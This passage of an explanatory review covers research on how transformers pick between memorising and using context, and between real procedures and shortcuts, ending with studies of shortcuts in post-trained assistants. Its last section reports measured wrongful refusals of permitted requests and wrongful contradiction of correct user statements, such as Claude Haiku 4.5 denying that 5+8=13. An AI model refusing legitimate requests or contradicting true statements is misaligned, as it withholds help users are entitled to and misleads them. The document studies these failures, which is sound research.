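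Both strategies use the second layer to attend to a label in the context and copy it, but they differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, the first layer's attention heads link each label to the item before it, as in an ordinary induction head. For the hybrid strategy, each token in the first layer attends mainly to itself. To check that the difference lies in the first layer, the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the model. This hardly changed the behaviour of versions from after the initial phase of training. When they instead froze the first layer partway through training, the model's behaviour stopped changing too.

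The shared layer also helps in-context learning emerge. When the researchers reshuffled the labels for every sequence, only in-context learning could solve the task, and the model made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a model that had already learned the hybrid strategy. In this setting, a model learned to use its context sooner when a competing strategy was also available.

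But the competitor must not develop too early. The researchers trained another model on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, then switched it to the usual data. If they switched early, in-context learning appeared for a while. If they switched late, it never appeared. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and they summarise it in a small mathematical model:

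loss = (context loss + μ) · hybrid loss + α · overlap

The context loss and the hybrid loss measure how far each strategy is from being fully learned. The overlap term penalises the network for using its first layer for both strategies. If μ is above zero, perfecting in-context learning still leaves some loss, which only the slower hybrid strategy can remove. If μ is zero, in-context learning alone can bring the loss to zero, so there is no reason to replace it.

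### Differences in learning speed

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, explain the same competition without assuming that the two strategies share parts of the network. They trained a transformer with one attention layer followed by an MLP on a fixed set of item-label pairs with two possible labels. It memorised the pairs when there were far fewer than about 10,000 and learned to use the context when there were far more. Near 10,000, some runs memorised and others used the context, but few ended in between.

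One might suppose that the network turned to the context because it had run out of room for memories. Nguyen and Reddy attribute the switch to speed instead. In their simplified model, the MLP memorises and the attention layer uses the context, and the model adds their scores. Early in training, the attention layer learns at a rate proportional to

c / n

where n is the number of pairs in the context and c is the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label. Memorising lowers c and so slows the learning of the attention layer, much as in gradient starvation. With more pairs to memorise, c stays high for longer, which leaves the attention layer time to learn. If the MLP can never memorise all the pairs, c never reaches zero and the network always learns to use the context eventually.

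After that, memorising continues slowly because it can still reduce the loss a little. The context strategy faded in their transformer when they penalised large weights more heavily in the attention layer than in the MLP. Once the model could answer from memory, this penalty shrank the attention layer's weights.

The two explanations are compatible because the networks differed. Nguyen and Reddy's network could memorise in its MLP, while Singh and colleagues' 2025 network had no MLPs and used the same second-layer heads for both strategies. An ordinary transformer has MLPs and several attention layers, so both effects could occur in it.

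### What preserves in-context learning?

In the Omniglot task, the query and its match in the context are usually different drawings of the same character, which makes matching harder. The hybrid strategy avoids this difficulty because it links the query to a fixed label. In 2025, the small model of coopetition led Singh and colleagues to remove the difficulty by making the matching image identical to the query. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer model, and in a 12-layer model it showed no sign of decline by the end of the run.

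Other changes to the data mostly delay the loss of in-context learning. In the 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues found that more character classes raised the peak of in-context accuracy and slowed its decline. More drawings per class also raised the peak, up to a point, but made the decline steeper. With the total fixed at 256,000 image-label pairs, 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each preserved in-context learning better than 1,600 classes with 160 drawings each. A Zipfian distribution with α = 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, but with α = 2, in-context learning never appeared.

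In the 2023 experiments, a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline of in-context learning altogether, and in-weights learning faded instead. Nguyen and Reddy seem to have found the opposite, that a penalty made in-context learning fade, probably because their penalty fell mainly on the part of the network that used the context. A penalty on the whole network may instead favour using the context, since one matching rule probably needs less weight than thousands of memorised labels.

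The decline also depends on architecture. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, reproduced it in an ordinary 12-layer transformer. Two other designs of the same final depth kept more of their in-context accuracy but were worse than the ordinary transformer at answering from memory. One applied a block of four layers three times, and the other started with four layers and grew by copying layers during training.

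### Trading loss against complexity

The experiments on task number and on training time may reflect the same trade-off. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe a transformer's answers as a mixture of two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor M knows only the training tasks, like the averaging predictor for regression. The generalising predictor G knows the distribution those tasks came from, like ridge regression. The transformer's prediction is approximately

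p · M + (1 − p) · G, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

When η is well below zero, the transformer generalises, and when η is well above zero, it memorises. After N training steps,

η = γ · N^(1−α) · Δloss − Δcomplexity

Δloss is the average loss of G minus that of M on the training tasks. Δcomplexity is ln 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β), where C is the compressed size of a predictor's code and data. M is larger because it has to store every task. The constants α, β and γ describe how the network learns, and the researchers estimate them from its behaviour.

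Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the transformer generalises. Since M has the lower loss, evidence for it accumulates with every step, although at a diminishing rate because of the exponent 1 − α. The transformer is halfway between the two predictors when η = 0, which happens at

N* = (Δcomplexity / (γ · Δloss))^(1 / (1−α))

If α = 0 and β = 1, this is essentially the switching point from the compression account, where a complex rule is preferred once it saves more bits in encoding the data than it takes to describe the rule.

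More tasks delay the switch because they make M more complex and bring its predictions closer to those of G, which shrinks Δloss. If α is 0.5 and additional tasks double Δcomplexity while halving Δloss, the switch comes 16 times later. A training run of ordinary length would end long before that, so the number of tasks would appear to have crossed a threshold.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on a classification task like Nguyen and Reddy's, and on a task where the model estimates the mix of balls in an urn. In each setting, they fitted only the three constants, using some combinations of task number and training time, and then predicted the results for the other combinations. For regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions. The average agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the average rank correlation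 was 0.97 for the urn task.

These figures partly reflect the choice of M and G, which already describe the transformers well at either extreme. But the formula also predicted the mixture of the two, and its values of p correlated at 0.98 or more with a direct measure of how close each transformer was to M and G. Transformers with wider MLPs memorised more, and the formula captured this with a smaller fitted complexity penalty.

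Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, more training only brought models closer to ridge regression. The formula instead predicts that such models will still drift towards memorising, but very slowly. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this drift in the urn task, even with many tasks. They also found that the time until the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the last two switches they observed came later than predicted.

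### A test on Markov chains

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) supports part of this account but suggests that memorising has a hard limit. It studies a two-layer transformer that predicts sequences from K different Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Given the sequence A B A B A, a model that only counts states would favour A, which makes up three of the five, while a model that counts transitions would predict B, because B followed A both times.

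The model can therefore generalise from either kind of count, or use either kind to work out which of the K memorised chains it is seeing. All models started by generalising from counts of single states. What happened next depended on K:

- Below a first threshold, they went on to memorise the chains and never learned to generalise from transitions.
- Above it, they abruptly formed an induction head that counted transitions, and so could predict new chains well.
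- In a middle range, they later lost this ability and memorised the chains after all.

The delay before this last change grew with K, roughly in proportion to 1 / (K₂ − K)², where K₂ is a second, higher threshold. Halving the distance to K₂ therefore made the delay about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues suggest that above K₂ the model generalises indefinitely, because it cannot reliably store and retrieve any of the chains.

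In the middle range, the models generalised first and memorised later, and more chains lengthened the delay, as Wurgaft and colleagues would predict. The outer ranges are harder to explain with their formula, which contains only two predictors and so cannot describe a model that skips the better way of generalising. Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to how fast the competing circuits form, as Nguyen and Reddy did for their network.

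The second threshold, K₂, conflicts more deeply with the formula. The formula predicts that memorising will eventually prevail if it has any advantage in loss, which it generally does when the number of tasks is finite. A limit on what the network can store would prevent this however long training continued, but the formula measures complexity by compressed size, which does not depend on the network. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. However, Gibson and colleagues inferred K₂ partly by extrapolating from the observed delays, and no finite training run can prove that an ability will never fade.

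### What about models trained on natural text?

We cannot yet apply any of these thresholds to a language model. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks, let alone count them. Without a count, we cannot tell which side of a threshold a model is on. Measuring the range of the tasks would be even harder, because text has no obvious equivalent of the angle between two functions.

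The artificial data are also far more repetitive than most text. In the two-layer Omniglot model, in-context learning had largely faded after about 20 million training sequences, when each character had been the query about 1,600 times. Some common facts may appear that often in a language model's training data, but rare names and the contents of individual documents usually do not. If fading depends on this kind of repetition, a language model might stop using its context for common facts but keep using it for rare ones, though these experiments do not test that.

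The closest evidence comes from Kapl and colleagues, who trained language models with up to 3 billion parameters on ordinary text. At the largest size, their grown and looped models gained more from additional context than a standard model did, as in the Omniglot task. However, they did not test whether the models lost this ability as training continued. That would require testing the same language model repeatedly late in training, with prompts that contradict facts it has seen many times.

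## Do transformers learn the procedure or a shortcut on multi-step problems?

For logic puzzles, route-finding and arithmetic, unlike ordinary text, we know exactly what procedure a model should follow, so researchers can tell when it does something else. These problems also take several steps, whereas the copying tasks take a single look-up, so a model may use the intended procedure for some steps and a shortcut for others.

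### Logic puzzles sampled in two ways

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT on puzzles made of facts, rules and a query. A small one might look like this:

facts: kind, old
rules: kind → tall; tall and old → calm; rich → proud
query: calm

The model has to decide whether the query follows. Here "kind" gives "tall", and "tall" and "old" together give "calm", so the answer is yes after two steps. The correct procedure, forward chaining, applies every rule whose conditions hold and repeats until nothing new appears. The words have no meaning in these puzzles, so background knowledge doesn't help.

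BERT is large enough to solve multi-step puzzles by forward chaining. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer performs one step of forward chaining. This version solved every puzzle that needs ten steps or fewer.

To see whether training would find such a solution, they generated puzzles in two ways. In rule-first sampling, they drew the facts and rules at random and then worked out which words were true. In label-first sampling, they chose at random which words were true and then drew facts and rules consistent with that choice. Either method can produce any puzzle in the permitted range, and forward chaining solves them all. Each dataset had 560,000 puzzles. The table gives accuracy by the number of steps a puzzle needs.

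| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

A model that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on both kinds of puzzle. Training on a mixture of the two did not solve the problem. The resulting model scored 95.6% on six-step puzzles from the same mixture, but only 55.2% on puzzles from a slightly changed version of label-first sampling that added alternative proofs.

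One of the cues was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more words provable but never fewer, so the answer is more often yes for puzzles with many rules. In the rule-first data, the answer was yes for 92.7% of the puzzles with 80 rules. The label-first data has the same tendency but to a different degree, so a model that relies on it in one dataset will misjudge puzzles from the other.

Zhang and colleagues removed this cue by discarding puzzles until yes and no were equally common for each number of rules. If a share p of the puzzles has the answer yes, and p is above one half, balancing keeps only 2(1 − p) of them. Ending up with the same number of puzzles therefore requires generating 1 / (2(1 − p)) times as many, or about seven times as many for puzzles with 80 rules. They generated 5.6 million puzzles to balance those with up to 80 rules. Retraining on the balanced set raised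 accuracy on six-step label-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%. On the balanced six-step puzzles, the original model scored 88.3% and the retrained one 94.4%, so the original model did not score lower simply because the puzzles were too hard.

The retrained model was still far from 99% on the label-first puzzles, probably because other cues remained. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also predict the answer, and combinations predict it better than single cues do:

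| Puzzles in the rule-first data with | Answer is yes | Data needed to balance them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and a certain average rule length | 97.5% | 20 times |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 56 times |

The work needed to remove the cues grows roughly exponentially with their number, and some cues may be too complicated for anyone to identify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all of them is infeasible.

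### Cues inside the answer

In these puzzles the cue was in the question, but when a model has to write an answer of several tokens, the answer can also contain a cue. Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the correct answer from the question and all the earlier correct tokens. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that this can keep a model from learning a simple procedure.

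Their task uses star-shaped graphs. Several arms lead away from a central start node, and the goal is the last node of one arm. The model receives the edges in random order, the start and the goal, and has to write the path. Take a star with two arms:

7 → 5 → 1 → 8
7 → 3 → 9 → 4

The prompt might list the edges as 1→8, 3→9, 7→5, 9→4, 5→1, 7→3, then give 7 as the start and 8 as the goal. The answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. During training, the model makes these predictions:

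| Correct tokens in view | Token to predict | Simplest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | trace the path back from 8 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | find the edge that starts at 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | find the edge that starts at 1 |

Only the first step out of node 7 requires planning. An induction head can predict the remaining steps without using the goal, because each node's successor comes right after it in the list of edges.

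Tracing the path back is also simple. The only edge into 8 comes from 1, the only edge into 1 comes from 5, and 5 is next to the start. But once the model has learned the look-up, it makes no errors on the later tokens, so they no longer provide a gradient for learning to work backwards. The model then has to learn the whole chain from the loss on the first step alone, and a partly correct chain does not lower that loss. If the network could choose among ten operations at each of four stages, only one combination in 10,000 would work. Parity is hard to learn for a similar reason.

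Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with random numbers as node names. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model from 2019, wrote the whole path correctly on new graphs of the same shape. Path lengths include the start node.

| Shape of the graph | Standard training | Answer written backwards | Correct tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
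| 2 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, paths of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

After standard training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. To confirm that it relied on the look-up, the researchers gave it a random neighbour of the start as the first step. On every shape except the one with 20 arms, GPT-2 Large then followed that arm to its end at least 99.7% of the time, whether or not the arm led to the goal.

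A developer who checked only next-token accuracy could miss this. On the graphs with five arms, a model that guesses the first step and looks up the rest gets the first token after the start right 20% of the time and the other three right every time. Its average next-token accuracy is 80%, although only 20% of its paths are correct.

Unlike the shortcut failures described so far, this one occurs on new examples from the training distribution. The look-up depends on correct earlier tokens, which the model is given during training but must produce itself afterwards. Training on more graphs of the same kind would not remove the cue.

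A different answer format did remove it. When the model wrote the path backwards from the goal, every step was a look-up with only one possible result. The researchers also replaced the correct tokens the model could see with placeholders, which forced it to work out the whole path from the graph. This worked on some graph shapes, and the model learned the last nodes of the path first, as we would expect if it was tracing the path back. On other shapes, models could not fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the placeholder method did not work consistently.

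Mamba, an architecture without attention, also failed under standard training, so the problem comes from how the models learn and is not specific to transformers. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models and leave open whether ordinary text causes the same failure.

### Which graphs teach a transformer to search?

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, avoided cues in the answer by asking only for the next node on the path, which let them study the effect of the training graphs alone. They measure a graph's difficulty by its lookahead, which is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. In the star above, the lookahead is 3, because a model has to look three steps ahead to tell the two arms apart.

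Random graphs usually have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger values are exponentially rarer. A model can do well on them without searching far. The researchers trained the same small transformer, with six layers, on 883 million examples from each of these distributions:

- **Random graphs.** The model had low accuracy at larger lookaheads, even at values such as 5 that occurred in its training data.
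- **Stars with varying numbers and lengths of arms.** The model did reasonably well on the balanced graphs described next, but less well on random ones.
- **Balanced graphs.** All lookaheads from 1 to 20 were equally common, and the researchers constructed the graphs so that simple heuristics would not help. The model was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph.

The results were similar when they wrote the graphs as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

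The partial success with stars contrasts with the result of Bachmann and Nagarajan, who found that GPT-2 Large stayed at chance even when they trained it on the first step alone. Saparov and colleagues used over 4,000 times as many graphs. Their stars also varied in length, so the model could learn part of the procedure from short stars before it needed the whole procedure for long ones. Their model could attend to tokens in both directions, which GPT-2 cannot. Any of these differences might explain why the results differ.

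Even with a good training distribution, the share of training runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the maximum graph size grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, models with more parameters did not consistently need less training to learn the task.

### Shortcuts that can be exact

To find out how the successful models searched, Saparov and colleagues traced which attention operations affected the output. In these models, the vector for each node stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges such sets. If node 1 leads to node 5 and node 5 leads to node 9, a merge records that node 1 leads to node 9. The distance covered can double with each merge, so three merges can cover eight steps, whereas following the edges one at a time would take eight look-ups.

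*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2023) uses "shortcut" to mean a computation that reaches the result of a long sequential process in far fewer layers than the process has steps. Such a computation does not have to rely on a spurious feature, and it can give the exact answer for every input up to a certain length. It is a shortcut in the usual sense only if it fails on out-of-distribution data.

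A learned procedure can fail on new inputs because training only has to make it work for the inputs that occur in training. When Saparov and colleagues limited the lookahead to 12 in training, the model could handle lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing beyond. Six layers were enough for a lookahead of 20 when the training data included it. The models often merged smaller sets than they could have, since the training graphs did not require more.

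Parity gives a simpler example. Instead of updating the answer bit by bit, a network could count all the ones in a string at once and look up whether that number is odd. This gives the right answer for every count the look-up covers. If no training string had more than 20 ones, training does not determine the output for 21. The network can therefore fail on longer strings, and on strings of ordinary length with unusually many ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan list Liu and colleagues' shortcuts among those that fail only on out-of-distribution data.

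### Arithmetic with shuffled premises

The balanced graphs helped because they made heuristics useless. Removing a regularity from the data can also leave a model worse off, as Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found with arithmetic. A typical problem is

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?

A 12-layer transformer, trained from scratch on problems with one to five steps, had to give the result immediately, without writing out intermediate values. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so results wrapped around after 22.

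When the premises always came in the order of the calculation, the model solved all new problems of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. It also worked step by step. Its accuracy collapsed when the researchers limited attention to six tokens, the length of one premise, so that it could not look back at the previous premise. Accuracy recovered quickly once they allowed it to look back further.

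However, each premise always referred to the variable just calculated, so this model could rely on position, as in the copying tasks, without checking which variable was named. Shuffling the premises removed this regularity, and the model failed to learn the procedure. Even on problems whose premises happened to be in order, its accuracy fell from 87% at three steps to 57% at four and 43% at five.

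Its errors point to another shortcut. In the example, a model can ignore the variables and chain the numbers, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct. Chaining no longer works if the second premise is b = 3 − a instead, because subtracting a reverses the signs of the numbers that went into it. The correct result is 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, or 22 modulo 23. The table shows accuracy on problems with ordered premises after training on shuffled ones. Guessing would give about 4%.

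| Subtracted variables | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step problems | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| Five-step problems | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

By contrast, the number of subtracted variables made little difference to the model trained on ordered premises, so subtracting a variable is not too hard for this kind of network.

Chaining alone would solve an estimated 35% of the five-step problems. A quarter of all steps after the first subtract a variable, so 0.75⁴, or 32%, of these problems contain no such step, and lucky guesses on the rest bring the total to about 35%. The model solved 37 to 43%, depending on the order of the premises. It must have learned more than chaining on shorter problems, since it solved 83% of the three-step problems with one subtracted variable.

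By the same calculation, chaining fails on nearly half of the training problems with two to five steps, yet the model still learned this shortcut, even with a larger training set. Varied data can favour a procedure only if the network is able to learn it. In the copying task of Kawata and colleagues, more varied gap lengths weakened the positional shortcut without making the induction head harder to learn. Shuffling the premises also removes a shortcut, but it makes the intended procedure harder because the model has to find each variable's definition before it can calculate.

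Lin and colleagues then tested four large language models from 2024 on three-step problems and told them to answer directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% without subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better than 30% on nine-step problems without subtracted variables, so the number of steps does not explain the drop. The order of the premises mattered much less. Chaining would produce this pattern, but nobody could compare these models with versions trained on ordered premises, so the models may instead find subtracting variables harder.

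### Which sentences teach a hierarchical rule?

In grammar, the training examples that determine whether a model learns the correct rule or a shortcut can come from a different task than the one where the shortcut appears. *Sometimes I am a Tree* studies whether models form questions by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule) or the first auxiliary (the linear rule). All the training questions fit both rules, but the conflict test contains sentences where only the hierarchical rule is right.

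Qin and colleagues traced the outcome to centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main clause, as in "The bird that can sing is asleep". In right-branching sentences, such as "I can hear the bird that is singing", the clause comes at the end. A question made from a centre-embedded sentence would reveal the correct rule, so the training data contained no such questions. But the models were also trained to repeat statements unchanged, and the researchers could include centre-embedded sentences in that task.

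Qin and colleagues trained 50 models with different random seeds on each version of the data. When the data had no centre-embedded statements to repeat, none of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Accuracy on the ordinary test was 100% in every case. They argue that predicting the next word of a centre-embedded sentence requires linking a verb to a subject some distance away, which is easier with a representation of the sentence's structure than with statistics about neighbouring words.

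A second task, putting verbs into the present tense, gave a similar result. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", a linear rule would match the verb to "cabinet" and give "is". With 5% centre-embedded sentences in training, most models did worse than chance on right-branching conflict sentences like this one. As the share rose to 50%, most learned the correct rule for both types.

Mixing the two types of statement made the outcome for questions unpredictable. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, some runs ended at about 100% on the conflict test and others at about 0%, although only the seed differed. Other runs never settled, and their accuracy on this test swung between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Neither the training loss nor the ordinary test accuracy revealed these differences or swings. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about which rule a dataset teaches.

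Variety in sentence structure led the models to adopt a general rule, and the dominant sentence type determined which one. When the centre-embedded statements used fewer than 5 structures, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the general hierarchical rule. But when 99% of the statements were right-branching, more variety among the remaining 1% made the models commit to the linear rule.

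### Can a model infer a rule it is never shown?

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, March 2026), a preprint from the company Kortical, used cellular automata to test whether transformers only extend patterns from similar training examples, as the results so far might suggest. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones.

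Three cells can form eight patterns. Gray trained a two-layer transformer to predict how the row develops, but left one pattern out of the loss wherever it occurred. Suppose the omitted pattern is 111, which gives 1. The most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0, so a model that predicts from similarity will get 111 wrong. Gray proves that several standard methods based on similarity must fail here.

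The visible data still contain indirect evidence about the hidden pattern. The transformer predicted four time steps in a row, each from its own previous prediction, so a wrong value for the hidden pattern leads to wrong values in visible cells one step later. Two time steps are enough to determine the correct value uniquely.

Gray also tested Rules D and G, which use five cells and so have 32 patterns.

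| Rule and training | Hidden patterns | Average accuracy on them | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule G | 8 of 32 | 99.5% | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D, predicting one time step only | 8 of 32 | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Rule 150, 50 passes through the data | 1 of 8 | 10.6% | 8 of 80 |
| Rule 150, 220 passes, patterns that had failed before | 1 of 8 | 71.5% | 47 of 60 |

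For Rule D, always giving the more common answer would score 62.5%, so the models that predicted only one step had learned nothing about the hidden patterns. The averages for Rule 150 mostly combine successful and failed runs, so they do not describe a typical run.

Gray attributes the differences between the rules to the number of visible patterns, which is 24 for Rules D and G but 7 for Rule 150. Hiding more of Rule D's patterns made learning harder, with a sharp drop in performance between 44% and 50% hidden.

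This refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples, but it does not show that they will find the right procedure whenever the data determine it. Lin and colleagues' training problems also ruled out chaining, but their model kept using it. Even in Gray's experiments, the information had to reach the weights in a usable form. When Gray rounded each prediction to 0 or 1 before the next step and approximated the gradients through the rounding, accuracy on Rule D fell to 65.5% and only one run in ten succeeded.

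### What writing out the steps changes

Gray's other experiment used ordinary teacher forcing and let the model write out its work. The model had to infer which two operations, such as a bit shift followed by an XOR, connected a few whole numbers, and then apply the same operations to another number. Training covered 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations, and the test used the missing pair. For four such pairs that Gray examined in detail, accuracy ranged from 28% to 73%. When the training answers left out the intermediate calculations, it ranged from 6% to 33%.

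Written steps help because each one is a short problem with its own training signal. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite proofs from 2023 that models can efficiently learn some multi-step tasks with such steps but cannot learn those tasks from the final answers alone. But the steps have to come before the hard decision. In the star graphs, the forward and backward answers contain the same nodes, but in the forward answer the model has to choose an arm before it has written any of the nodes that could justify the choice.

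*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reviews earlier findings that when models don't write out their steps, they often cannot combine two facts they have learned unless they have trained on questions that require combining facts. For example, a model may have learned which country a composer was born in and what that country's capital is, but still fail to name the capital of the composer's country of birth.

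Saparov and colleagues trained transformers to write out a search one node at a time, going back after a dead end. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation in total.

Written steps can also introduce the cue that caused the failure on star graphs. In training, the model is given the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one, so it can learn to continue a solution without learning to begin one. Developers can check for this by scoring the first difficult step separately, as Bachmann and Nagarajan did.

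## Which shortcuts are found in large language models now?

A large language model assistant has to work out what kind of answer a request calls for, such as an explanation, computer code, sympathy, a correction or a refusal. Post-training teaches these behaviours through examples, from which the model can learn to associate a behaviour with an incidental feature of the request.

### One dataset for each behaviour

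Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. Suppose the prompts in a programming dataset happen to be very formal, while those in the other datasets are not. Formal language is then a spurious feature, and the model can learn to write code whenever a request sounds formal. This can happen even if every example is correct, because the correlation exists only in the combined data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) name this problem after the separate datasets, or "chunks".

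Such a shortcut is harder to define than the word-overlap rule in natural language inference, where every sentence pair had a correct label. Post-training data include cases where a behaviour is appropriate but rarely include cases where it is not. A dataset of corrected falsehoods, for example, teaches a model to contradict users but may contain no true statements that the model should accept.

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, found a clear case in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. When they asked "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They then asked about 2+5=7 in many different wordings, 20 times each:

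| Question | Share of "no" answers |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |

Haiku could evidently do the sum, and the researchers found no clear pattern in the wordings that led to a denial. Anthropic does not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot check which examples caused this.

### Searching for failures

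Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF that searches for such failures automatically and needs no access to a model's internals. The user first writes a rubric, which describes a behaviour and when it is inappropriate. SURF also needs a stock of short descriptions of prompts, such as "the query is in Russian". The researchers took theirs from the training data of Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from Meta's Llama 3.1. The search then repeats these steps:

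1. SURF draws up to five descriptions, and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them.
2. The model under test answers the prompt.
3. Another language model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. Scores above 70 indicate an unambiguous failure.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and becomes more likely to draw their descriptions again.

The weight of a description is the sum of the scores of all the kept prompts that used it. If two yes-or-no questions scored 90 and 80 and a prompt about cars scored 30, "yes-or-no question" would have a weight of 170 and "about cars" a weight of 30, so SURF would draw the first nearly six times as often as the second.

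The table gives the share of 75 search outputs that violated each rubric. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Claude models, from the smallest to the most capable.

| Model | Wrongful contradiction | Wrongful refusal | Unneeded code | Analysis that ignores other needs | Unneeded maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 100% | 28% | 12% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 100% | 15% | 91% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 32% | 39% | 0% |
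| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 100% | 0% | 63% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 13% | 12% | 88% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13% | 100% | 4% | 60% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 85% | 97% | 47% | 100% | 13% |

These figures are failure rates among prompts selected by a search for failures, not among ordinary users' prompts. Haiku's 52% means that 39 of the 75 prompts selected in a search for wrongful contradictions produced one. With the usual settings of 360 prompts per round, 5 to 15 rounds and 15 parallel runs, a search tries between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts. A model that failed on one prompt in a thousand would produce 27 to 81 failures even if the search were not directed towards them. If the final 75 prompts included as many of those failures as possible, the model would score between 36% and 100%.

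The figures are also only a rough guide to differences between models. A low score can mean that the search missed a model's shortcuts, which Murray and colleagues consider possible for the maths rubric. Tülu 3 may look worse than it should because the descriptions came from its own training data. Opus 4.5 was a judge, so it scored its own answers as well as the other models'.

The failures usually persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. They took 45 top prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. Except on the maths rubric, the models generally failed in tens of percent of cases, only slightly less often than with the original wording.

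All these tests used a single message with nothing before it. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which describe the intended behaviour at length, failures became much rarer but did not disappear. People who use Claude through Anthropic's app may therefore see fewer failures than developers who send requests without a system prompt.

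### Tracing failures to the training data

A second tool, TURF, looks for the training examples behind a failure. It requires the training data, so Murray and colleagues applied it to Tülu 3, whose developers have released theirs. In advance, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. TURF sorts the descriptions of the prompts into 25,000 groups of similar ones. It then analyses a failure in three steps:

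1. One language model describes the faulty answer without knowing what is wrong with it, and another picks out the descriptions responsible for the failure. A single model that did both tended to report only that the answer ignored the instructions.
2. For each chosen description, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers.
3. It counts which features the corresponding training prompts have in common. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failing prompt with the highest count.

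In one case, a user asked the model to explain mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in at most ten words and without code, but the model wrote code. Among the 1,000 matches, 847 had a prompt that mentioned a programming concept and only 3 had a prompt in Korean, so the programming concept was the likely trigger.

With TURF and direct searches of the data, the researchers linked several failures to patterns in Tülu 3's training data:

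| Prompt | Failure | Pattern in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Uses formal vocabulary | Writes code that nobody asked for | "Elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset |
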